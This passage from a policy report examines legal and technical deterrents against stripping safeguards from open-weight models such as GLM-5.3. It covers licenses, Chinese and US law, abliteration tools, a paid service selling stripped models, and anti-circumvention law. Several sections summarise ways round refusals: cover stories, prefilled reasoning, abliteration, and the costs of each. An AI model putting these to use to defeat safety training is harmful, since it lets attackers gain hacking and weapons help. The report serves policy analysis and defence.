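Meta's wording could also make its ban on removing safety measures weaker against the users it excludes. The policy, including the ban, binds anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4, so an excluded German user would have all the duties without receiving any rights. An American court might doubt that someone who received nothing in return had made a binding promise.

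Companies have more reason to take the exclusion seriously than hobbyists, who have no product to withdraw. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that builds an excluded model into a product for the EU market can become responsible for the original developer's duties under the AI Act. A German software company would probably choose another model to avoid those duties.

### The strongest open models are now Chinese

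Neither Meta's terms nor American courts have much influence over the open-weight models that now matter most. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking ability on two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which are Chinese. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June, but later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at developing exploits.

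GLM-5.3 then overtook both. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it leads the open-weight models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, and scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Two events in June show that a government's power applies differently to closed and open models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. The next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 under the MIT license. Z.ai was already on an American trade blacklist, but that list restricts what Americans may sell to the company and doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

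Z.ai has little to enforce because its GLM-5.3 license does not ban removing safeguards. An older Z.ai license, available in the public database ScanCode LicenseDB, placed any dispute under Chinese law.

A model's license terms can also change when it crosses a border. NVIDIA offers the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in its own catalog, where the *GLM-5.3 Flash* page puts the download under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement and lists the MIT license as additional information. A user who downloads the model there has an agreement with an American company, which could in principle add a ban on removing safeguards and sue in an American court. The agreement currently has no such ban, and anyone who disliked one could download the same weights from Z.ai.

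### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Anthropic's study of 29 September gives the most detailed account of what a Chinese model could do with its safeguards removed. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on isolated computers against targets set up for the tests. It nearly tied with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which involves exploiting known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the gap was small enough to be chance. In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

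Vonk reports that in a more realistic test, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, using less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known Chrome bug in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

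Other testers found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models, mostly because they counted differently:

| Tester | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Best American score reported | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 12% | 14% | Complete exploits, each attempt counted separately |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial progress |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% | Progress pooled over three attempts |

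The comparison also depends on which American model is used. Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with newer American models. It estimated that, overall, GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by about four months on hacking, but called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

Anthropic asked GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world and tried each of three ways around its refusals 50 times. GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time when the researchers said it was taking part in an authorized exercise, and 92% when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning as if it had already agreed. The abliterated version complied every time. Claude resisted the cover story, but the other two methods were impossible to try because Anthropic does not let customers edit Claude's weights or write its reasoning. Much of Claude's advantage therefore comes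 from being closed, and would disappear if Anthropic published the weights.

As far as is known, nobody has publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found none by 6 October, about six weeks after the weights came out, and took this as a reason to doubt calls to ban open models. Six weeks is short, and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record at Z.ai for investigators to find. But Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the same abilities, so high scores alone do not show that the release did more harm than good.

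### What Chinese law asks of developers

China mainly regulates AI that companies offer to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for people in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop models without offering them to the public there. A company that only published weights would largely fall outside them. Z.ai also runs a chatbot in China, so it has to keep forbidden content out of the chatbot's answers. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

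Under a 2024 technical standard, regulators expect a company to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Many of the questions concern political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would refuse to write an exploit. The company tests its own service with the filters running, and the test does not measure whether the model's refusals would survive abliteration.

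No Chinese rule in force appears to require developers to make safeguards hard to remove before they publish weights, or to forbid other people from removing them. A voluntary framework that Chinese authorities backed in September 2025 does list the misuse of open-source models among the risks of AI. Since that month, China has also banned people from maliciously removing the labels that identify AI-generated content and from supplying tools for doing so. It could ban tools such as Heretic in the same way.

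Anyone who offered the Chinese public a chatbot with its safeguards removed would break China's rules on AI services. Those rules do not cover an American who downloads GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, removes its safeguards and uses it at home.

### How far technical defenses travel

Tamper-resistant training is part of a model's weights, so it makes safeguards equally hard to remove in every country. Unlike a law, it works without anyone having to find the person responsible or persuade a court. However, it protects only the models whose developers chose to use it.

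Most of Z.ai's defenses do not cross borders with the downloaded model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training is in the file that people download.

Z.ai used its planned two-week delay to give selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It announced the model on 14 August and published the weights on 25 August, three days early by noze's count. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on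 safety grounds before. A delay gives defenders a head start of days, but it doesn't change the weights unless the developer uses the time to harden them.

Filtering the original training data would have been a poor fit for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai wanted the model to be good at finding security holes and trained it by letting it practice. Z.ai's model card attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to training after the base model was finished, and says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A filter might have slowed this, but the practice taught the model much of what a filter would have been meant to keep out. A developer can hardly remove the security skills it is selling, though it can still protect the model's refusals.

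One country therefore gains little by requiring tamper-resistant training only from its own developers. If an American open model matched GLM-5.3 but cost $50,000 to strip of its safeguards, an attacker would strip GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 instead. The American defense would deter attackers only while the American model was clearly better than every undefended model, and such leads have been short. GLM-5.3's weights came out ten weeks after GLM-5.2's release, and Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 by then.

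### Do international commitments cover open weights?

An agreement among the main countries with open-weight developers could close that gap, but no known international commitment from 2026 requires tamper resistance or obliges one country to enforce another's rules on removing safeguards. The declaration from February's AI summit in New Delhi, which both the United States and China endorsed, treats open-source AI mainly as a way to spread the technology's benefits.

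Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, as did Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments make no exception for open-weight models, so a signatory that took them literally would have to consider what its model could do after someone removed its safeguards. But the commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and Z.ai does not appear to have published any.

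## How do different kinds of users respond to each deterrent?

The effect of a deterrent depends on what a user has to lose and how much skill and money they have. If a large bank and a teenager were each considering removing the same safeguards, the threat of a lawsuit would worry the bank more, while a $5,000 computing bill would stop the teenager but not the bank.

Users who want models without safeguards fall roughly into five groups: companies with legal departments, hobbyists and researchers, businesses that sell access, criminals, and states. The groups overlap, since a hobbyist can start charging for access and a criminal can buy it. Most of the evidence concerns what people publish, sell or advertise, because researchers can't watch people use a model at home.

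### What people build with uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study of cybercrime, counted more than 11,000 uncensored models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, and collected 17,104 models that generate text. Many had incomplete descriptions, so the researchers also traced which models and training data each one came from. A model fine-tuned on a collection of harmful answers, for example, was probably uncensored even if its description left this out.

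A classifier trained on 2,436 models already known to be uncensored or not labeled 11,598 of the collected models as uncensored. When given 55 harmful requests, 84 uncensored models complied 69% of the time on average, and 22 other models complied 23% of the time.

This study's "uncensored" category includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model in this category, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads, but its developer had released it without any moderation. The study's download totals therefore overstate the demand for models whose safeguards were removed.

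About 5,300 of the models came with files describing their design. Of these, 53% used Meta's Llama design, 22% used Mistral's and 10% used Alibaba's Qwen2. Three-quarters of all the uncensored models were compressed copies. Only 548 came from abliteration, but the researchers collected their data by July 2025, before Heretic made the method easy. By May 2026, according to research that NPR cites, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those stripped of safeguards in other ways.

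Uploaders described 3,446 of the models as suitable for sexual role-play and 413 (under 4%) as suitable for offensive hacking. These descriptions show what uploaders expected people to want from the models, which may differ from how people used them.

### Companies with legal departments

A company may want a model without safeguards to test its own security, or because ordinary models keep refusing harmless work. It can usually find the skill and the few thousand dollars needed to remove the safeguards. But it also has customers and assets to lose and insurers to satisfy, so legal deterrents probably affect it more than technical ones.

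The evidence that businesses respond to legal deterrents is indirect. Even companies far too small for GLM-5.3's $10 billion condition to apply are advised to record it in a compliance register, which suggests that businesses take license terms seriously. They also reacted when the US government was reportedly considering a ban on the domestic use of Chinese open models in July 2026. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes an open letter in which NVIDIA's chief executive defended open weights, with the support of Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Companies that expected everyone to ignore a ban would have had less reason to oppose it. But NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, and the proposal concerned where models came from, not whether they still had safeguards.

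Some companies can do the same work without a model whose safeguards have been removed. OpenAI and Anthropic let organizations register to use the models that are best at finding and exploiting security holes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company that passes the vetting loses little by obeying a ban on removing safeguards. Smaller security teams may not get access. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai used this argument to justify publishing GLM-5.3.

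A company would probably respond to tamper-resistant training by choosing another model, because a company that needs a dependable product has little reason to try to break the model's defenses.

### Hobbyists and researchers

Hobbyists often want a model that will write fiction or sexual role-play without refusing, while researchers want to find out what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Neither group needs much money, and hobbyists don't need much skill either, since, according to NPR, Heretic takes two lines of instructions.

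Most projects that use uncensored models look harmless. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 229 such projects on GitHub and classified only 14 as malicious. Those 14 were mainly for sexual role-play or storytelling, much of which is legal between adults. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 projects it examined as explicitly malicious. The two teams searched at different times and classified projects differently, so the real proportion of malicious projects is uncertain.

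A legal notice can change what hobbyists do even without a lawsuit. The Heretic project removed its Llama models after receiving a notice from Meta, though it also began copying its code to other sites. Researchers are more exposed to legal pressure than hobbyists because they publish under their own names and often work for universities, whose lawyers may object to a breach even if the developer would never sue over it.

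Tamper-resistant training may affect hobbyists more than any of the other four groups. Someone who relies on an automated tool can't necessarily repair it when it fails on a new model. A defense that broke Heretic would stop such people from removing that model's safeguards until someone more skilled updated the tool. An update could take longer now that the original project accepts no changes. No one appears to have tested this.

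### Businesses that sell access to stripped models

The startup Abliteration began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed on 31 August 2026, six days after Z.ai published the weights. Prices start at $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The German technology site heise online covered the company a week later in *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026). The article's summary describes the service as useful to security teams but also as a new risk of misuse.

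Abliteration advertises to people who test systems for weaknesses, many of whom have legitimate reasons to want a model that writes attack code. But Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, cites tests by the news site TechCrunch in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

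Hugging Face can't take down Abliteration's altered version of GLM-5.3, because Abliteration runs the model itself and doesn't offer the weights for download (*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It*, 2026). The license doesn't prevent this either, since Z.ai expressly allows changes to the model. Abliteration may have chosen GLM-5.3 partly because of the license, but it was also the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

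Liability is a more serious threat to a business like this, which has a name, an office in Palo Alto and income to lose. A spokesperson told Wright that the models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Prosecutors and bereaved families are especially likely to take legal action over those subjects, so fear of it could explain the limits. The company may also simply find such material unacceptable.

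Abliteration also advertises that it keeps no record of what customers type or receive. This attracts customers who want privacy, but it would leave the victim of a crime with little evidence. According to Mills, business customers can have audit logs and set their own rules for blocking content. A company worried about compliance can therefore keep the records that a fraudster would avoid.

Wright reported that when the service launched, no federal policy required American developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The government had introduced voluntary safety checks before release, but exempted open-source models. One proposal aimed at such sellers comes from *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. It recommends legal obligations for inference providers, which are companies that run models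 for other people. Regulators can find these companies far more easily than they can find everyone who downloads a model.

Smaller sellers have often ignored license terms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 websites that offered uncensored models, most of them for sexual role-play and ten for hacking or malicious code. Of the 98 open-weight models the sites used, 25 had licenses that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the 52 sites broke such a restriction.

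These numbers show that many sellers broke a clear term, but licenses may still have deterred others. The operators of the other 27 sites may have avoided restricted models because of the license, or may never have wanted to use one. The terms concerned commercial use, so these figures don't show how sellers respond to a ban on removing safeguards.

Some sellers make license breaches harder to notice by renaming the models they use. Muah.AI, a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month, gave its two uncensored models new names such as "LLMv1". Researchers had to read its users' discussions to identify them. A developer trying to enforce its license would have to do similar work for each site.

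A seller can also spread the cost of defeating a technical defense over many customers. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to abliterate GLM-5.3, and 220 monthly payments of $20 would cover that. If a better defense made removal ten times as expensive, the seller would need 2,200 payments, or about 183 customers for a year, plus enough to cover the cost of running the model. A hobbyist who gives models away would probably not spend $44,000. Stronger safeguards could therefore reduce the number of people who strip models, and some of those who stop could become the sellers' customers.

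### Criminals

An open-weight model gives a criminal privacy as well as fewer refusals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that private models could help criminals with the many tasks an attack involves, including breaking into a network and then spreading through it.

Criminals still use closed models, even though the companies that run them can see the requests. In May 2024, the security company Trend Micro found that criminals were slow to adopt AI and mostly jailbroke existing commercial models instead of training their own. Open models have improved greatly since then. But according to Wright, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had detected several attempts over the previous eight months to use Claude for biological or conventional weapons. A company can detect such attempts only on its own service, so we can't tell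 from these cases how many people had moved to private models.

Advertisements give a partial view of the criminal market. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted ready-made services such as WormGPT, whose seller claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B. The paper counts this early open model as uncensored in its original form. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative. One shared a script for a program called DarkGPT and recommended four uncensored models to run it with.

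The listings suggest that criminals with little skill can rely on those with more. The forum member in NPR's report who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls fits this pattern. But that case and NPR's other one, from a pro-ISIS chat room, are anecdotes. Nobody has shown that the would-be scammer or the chat room user committed a crime, or that a model told them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

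A license has almost no effect on someone who already risks prison for fraud. Takedowns could make more difference to criminals who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards, but that offering everyone models without them creates a further risk.

### States

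Military and intelligence agencies may want models without safeguards for espionage and hacking. They have the money and staff to remove safeguards from almost any model they can download, and the richest can train their own.

Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT with a Llama model despite Meta's ban on military use, and published a paper about it under their own names. That is a single case, but it suggests they expected no penalty.

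State-backed hackers have used closed models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign, and that Anthropic had banned the group's accounts. A group that loses access has another reason to run its own model. According to Wright, Anthropic now thinks both state and non-state groups will likely use models like GLM-5.3 to cause harm, although no serious attack had been publicly tied to GLM-5.3 by early October.

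Tamper-resistant training would have to become far stronger to matter to a well-funded agency. Even $44,000 is less than a skilled engineer's yearly salary in many countries. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might slow an agency that lacks that knowledge, but a major military power probably has its own experts and documents.

### Copying, switching and waiting

The simplest way for people in all five groups to avoid a deterrent is to download a model that somebody else has stripped of its safeguards. This usually avoids both the developer's contract and the work of removing them. Copies also spread without the original uploader's help. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a third of the uncensored models it studied on at least one of five other platforms, including 1,670 on the Chinese hub ModelScope.

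Another response is to switch to a model with weaker safeguards or a more permissive license. Abliteration did something similar in October 2026, when it added a cheaper service based on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Its reason was apparently price, since it described the new model as a less expensive alternative, but the change shows that a seller doesn't depend on one developer. If the "1017" in the base model's name is its release date, the company again needed only six days to add the service.

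Switching models takes effort too. A business must test the new model and may have to rewrite software built around the old one. A hobbyist who only wants uncensored fiction can switch in an afternoon. Someone who needs the best available hacking ability has few models to choose from, so a defense on the leading open model would inconvenience that person most.

People can also wait for an open model to match the closed one they want. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, estimated that this open model's hacking ability in June 2026 was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Someone who wanted either closed model without safeguards therefore had to wait four to six months for an open equivalent. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates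 AI hacking threat* (2026) likened GLM-5.2's ability to carry out long tasks to that of newer American models, which would make the wait shorter.

Delay hinders an attacker with a deadline more than a hobbyist, who can easily wait. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Attackers had to exploit the flaws before website owners installed the fixes, so a delay of even a few days could have protected some sites. But a state planning an operation years ahead can wait for the next release, and so can a fraudster whose scam would work just as well later.

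### Which deterrents affect which groups?

In the table below, "evidence" means at least one documented case supports the entry. Some entries rest on a single case, and two come from image models or image services, which have a longer record. The license column includes acceptable-use policies.

| Group | License | Hub takedown | Liability | Tamper-resistant training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
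| Companies with legal departments | **Evidence, indirect:** advisers tell companies to record even terms that don't apply to them | **Inference:** little effect if the company has saved a copy | **Inference:** strong effect, because the company has assets and customers to lose | **Inference:** most would choose another model or apply for vetted access |
| Hobbyists and researchers | **Evidence, one case:** Heretic removed its Llama models after Meta's notice, whose legal basis is unknown | **Evidence, image models:** users moved 5,000 models to another hub | **Inference:** may discourage people from publishing under their own names | **Inference:** stops people who rely on automated tools until someone updates the tools |
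| Businesses that sell access | **Evidence:** 25 of 52 websites broke limits on commercial use | **Inference:** no effect on a seller that runs its own copy | **Evidence, image services:** San Francisco's lawsuit closed or blocked several nudification sites | **Inference:** sellers can spread the cost over their customers |
| Criminals | **Inference:** almost no effect | **Inference:** may slow those who can't strip a model themselves | **Inference:** the underlying crime already carries heavier penalties | **Evidence, few listings:** forum users recommend ready-made models, which avoid the cost |
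| States | **Evidence, one case:** Chinese military researchers used Llama despite Meta's ban | **Inference:** no effect on stored copies | **Inference:** little effect, because foreign courts seldom have power over them | **Inference:** the cost is small compared with their budgets |

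## Do legal and technical deterrents strengthen each other or replace each other?

Legal and technical deterrents strengthen each other when they block different ways of getting a model without safeguards, and replace each other when either one alone would have stopped the same person. Someone who wants such a model can remove the safeguards themselves, download a copy that somebody else has stripped, or switch to another model. Tamper-resistant training directly affects only the first option, while takedowns and penalties for sharing mainly affect the second.

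### The cheapest way to get a stripped model

A user who cares only about cost takes the cheapest of the three:

cost = min(S, D, W)

S is the cost of stripping the model, D is the cost of getting a stripped copy, and W is the cost of switching to another model, including any loss of quality. S has a practical part and a legal part:

S = t + p × F

Here t is the cost of the work and computing, p is the probability of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. D has the same form, with the effort of finding a copy in place of t.

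The legal part comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which treats offenders as people who weigh the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and severity matters. If stripping costs $4.50 in computing and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected penalty is 50 cents, which brings S to $5.

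Suppose stripped copies are free and, for now, that no other model will do. The numbers below are invented:

| Deterrents | Cost of stripping | Cost of a stripped copy | What the user pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Tamper-resistant training | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Action against copies | $5 | $200 | $5 |
| Both | $5,000 | $200 | $200 |

The $200 cost of getting a stripped copy could be $150 worth of searching plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty. Tamper-resistant training alone adds nothing to the user's cost, because the user can download a stripped copy for free. Action against copies alone adds only $5, because the user can strip the model for that amount instead. Together they add $200, so they are complements.

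Now suppose the user could switch to a similar model and strip its safeguards for a total of $20. With both deterrents in place, the user would pay $20 instead of $200. The two deterrents are still complements, but most of their joint benefit is gone. Making the first model harder to strip would not help.

The $200 is the least realistic number in the table. Hubs offer thousands of stripped models for free, and people often re-upload those that are taken down. As long as a copy costs almost nothing, tamper-resistant training does little to stop users who are willing to download one.

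### Will anybody publish a copy?

Tamper-resistant training can also make stripped copies scarcer, because somebody has to remove a model's safeguards before anyone can share the stripped version. Suppose 1,000 people can strip a new model, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result. The probability that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

Suppose that a technical deterrent cuts each person's chance to a tenth, that a legal one does the same, and that the two together cut it to a hundredth. The table gives the probability that no stripped copy appears:

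| Each person's chance of publishing, before any deterrent | No deterrent | Either deterrent | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 99% |

For the popular model (top row), the first deterrent adds 37 percentage points and the second adds over 50, so they are complements. For the less popular model (bottom row), the first adds over 50 points and the second only about 9, so they are substitutes. One deterrent is therefore unlikely to be enough for the models whose safeguards people most want to remove.

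This assumes each deterrent works just as well on people the other failed to stop. If both deter the same casual hobbyists, the second would add much less than it does in the table.

### When one deterrent is enough

A company with a legal department is the simplest case of substitution. Suppose it would gain $50,000 from using a model with its safeguards removed, but its lawyers estimate a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million. The expected legal cost is $200,000, so the company leaves the safeguards in place. Adding $5,000 to the cost of removing them would not change that decision, because the legal risk is already enough to deter the company.

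More generally, a person strips a model if the gain is greater than t + p × F. Suppose the technical cost is $60 and the expected penalty is $100:

| Gain from stripping | Technical deterrent only | Legal deterrent only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred |
| $80 | Not deterred | Deterred | Deterred |
| $130 | Not deterred | Not deterred | Deterred |
| $200 | Not deterred | Not deterred | Not deterred |

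Legal and technical deterrents are substitutes when a person would gain $40 from removing a model's safeguards and complements when the person would gain $130. Whether they are substitutes or complements overall depends on how many people would gain each amount, and nobody has measured that.

An anonymous criminal probably faces almost no expected penalty for breaching a license, so there is hardly any legal deterrent for a technical one to add to. A startup that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed may be closer to the third row, since it has a lot to gain but can be identified and located. The two deterrents may therefore work together best against businesses.

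### Precautions that help the police

Economists have studied a similar question about precautions against theft. In a 1991 article, Steven Shavell pointed out that a visible precaution can protect a house partly by sending thieves next door. A hidden precaution can protect everyone, because thieves cannot tell which houses have it.

In 1998, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in the large cities where drivers could buy it, and the drivers who paid for it received less than a tenth of the benefit. Lojack complements the criminal law because it makes the police more likely to catch the thief. A steering-wheel lock, by contrast, makes a car harder to steal but does not help the police find it.

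Tamper-resistant training is more like the steering-wheel lock. An attacker soon discovers that a model is resistant and can switch to another, and the developer learns nothing about the attempt. Stronger resistance could help investigators indirectly if removing a model's safeguards took weeks on rented chips, because the cloud company would have payment records that a court could order it to produce. But the best defenses for a usable small model add less than an hour of computing to the attack, and a cloud company could hardly distinguish the attack from ordinary fine-tuning.

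Other technical tools might do more to help enforce the law. Casper and colleagues include methods for tracing a model's origin among the main areas that need research. A hidden mark that survived stripping and compression would help a hub recognize a copy under a new name. If a developer could give each registered downloader a slightly different mark, it might be able to identify who first shared a leaked copy. That would be closer to Lojack, but it would reduce the privacy that people want from open weights.

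### Does the law protect digital locks on AI models?

Copy protection is the best-known case of a law designed to support a technical barrier. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, makes it illegal to get around a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also bans supplying tools made for that purpose. If Section 1201 covered trained refusals, it would penalize both the person who removes them from a model and the programmer who publishes a tool for doing so.

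The law has had mixed success in stopping people from copying DVDs. Film studios encrypted their discs, and in 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption. The studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted it. The trial judge rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to qualify for legal protection, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting or linking to the program. In 2004, courts stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software, and the company closed that year. Free programs stayed online, and people kept copying DVDs at home.

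A weak lock backed by law drove a company out of business but did not stop volunteers. A similar law for AI models might also shut down businesses that sell access to models without their safeguards, but have much less effect on hobbyists who share such models under false names.

Section 1201 probably does not cover trained refusals, however. Researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, largely because the testing did not seem to violate the law in the first place. It gave two reasons for doubting that refusal training counts as an access control:

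- **Refusals do not work like a lock.** Under the statute, a measure controls access if people need to supply information, such as a password, or apply some process with the owner's authority. A model that refuses some requests still answers an almost unlimited variety of others without any key.
- **Refusals break by accident.** Harmless fine-tuning can weaken them, which makes it harder to call them an effective control.

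Better tamper-resistant training could answer the second objection but not the first. Henderson and Lemley add that nobody needs to bypass anything to get weights that a developer has published. The statute also protects only copyrighted works, and they doubt that weights qualify. A developer could encrypt part of a model and give the key only to vetted users. This would look much more like a lock, but that part of the model would no longer be open.

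The Copyright Office was mainly considering hosted services such as ChatGPT, and courts can disagree with it. Recent cases about collecting data from websites suggest how courts might reason. In December 2025, a court dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files, which tell automated programs what not to copy. The court called such files "merely requests" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). An acceptable-use policy is also a request, so breaking one would probably not violate section 1201 either.

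Other courts have been more receptive to claims where a website uses a technical barrier. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* describes two 2026 decisions that let claims proceed over the alleged bypassing of YouTube's "rolling cipher" to download videos. Abliteration falls somewhere between these examples. It takes deliberate technical work, unlike ignoring a robots.txt file, but the person doing it already has the whole model.

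A hub that makes people request access to a model has something like a technical access control. In August 2026, a court let Reddit pursue a claim against a company that had allegedly bypassed Google's protections to collect Reddit posts from search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that a copyright owner need not have approved the specific barrier, as long as the owner broadly authorized measures to control access. By that reasoning, a developer might be able to base a claim on a hub's access control. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office, most trial courts have held that using a valid login without permission is not circumvention, so someone who gave a false name to get access would probably not violate the anti-circumvention law.

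American appeals courts also disagree about whether an anti-circumvention claim needs any connection to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, does not require one, but the Federal Circuit does (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026, *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*). In a leading Federal Circuit case, a maker of garage-door openers failed to stop a rival from selling a compatible remote control. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"* (2026), warns against letting companies put a "thin technical wrapper" around interests unrelated to copyright and then invoke this law. Refusal training might be a good example of such a wrapper, since its purpose is to prevent harm rather than copying.

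### Where the lock and the law already work together

Section 1201 fits a hosted model much better. In a proposed amended complaint against the Storm-2139 group, Microsoft (2025) accused its members of bypassing the system that checks customers' access keys and of supplying software that helped others do so. It also accused them of bypassing its content filters, but the key system was its main example of an access control. As an alternative to proving its losses, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. For 2,500 violations, that is $500,000 to $6.25 million for each of the two claims.

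These are accusations, not findings by a court, but the case illustrates how a technical barrier can support a lawsuit. The key system marked a clear boundary that the group allegedly crossed. The court's orders gave Microsoft faster access to evidence held by other companies, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) lists deterring others as one purpose of the lawsuit.

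Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) concludes that protections against misuse work only when technical and legal systems can enforce them. A downloaded model has no system of access keys, so there is much less for the same laws to apply to.

Congress could extend anti-circumvention law to trained safeguards, but that would also put people who test them at legal risk. In *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the 2024 recommendation because it meant that common testing methods, such as jailbreak prompts, did not violate section 1201. If the law covered safeguards, researchers would need exemptions, which the government reconsiders every three years. Those exemptions allow people to bypass a measure but not to distribute tools for doing it, so a researcher could strip a model's safeguards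 for a study but not publish the program used to do it. A ban limited to distributing stripped copies, or to stripping a model to commit a crime, would interfere less with research.

### California's license requirement

California's AI Transparency Act already connects a license to a technical feature by requiring licensees to preserve a model's ability to add hidden markers to its output. The act covers large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio.

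Here the legal and technical deterrents strengthen each other. The technical feature makes the license easier to enforce because it puts a marker in the model's output, which anyone can check for by running a modified model. The license and the statute then require users to stop using a model that fails this check. Without that legal duty, users could remove the feature freely.

The Act requires the markers in an image or video to be extremely difficult to remove where technically feasible, but it sets no such standard for the part of the model that adds them. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act until August 2026. From January 2027, the amended Act also bars websites from knowingly offering downloads of systems that do not add the required markers. It thus addresses both the person who modifies a model and the hub that distributes it.

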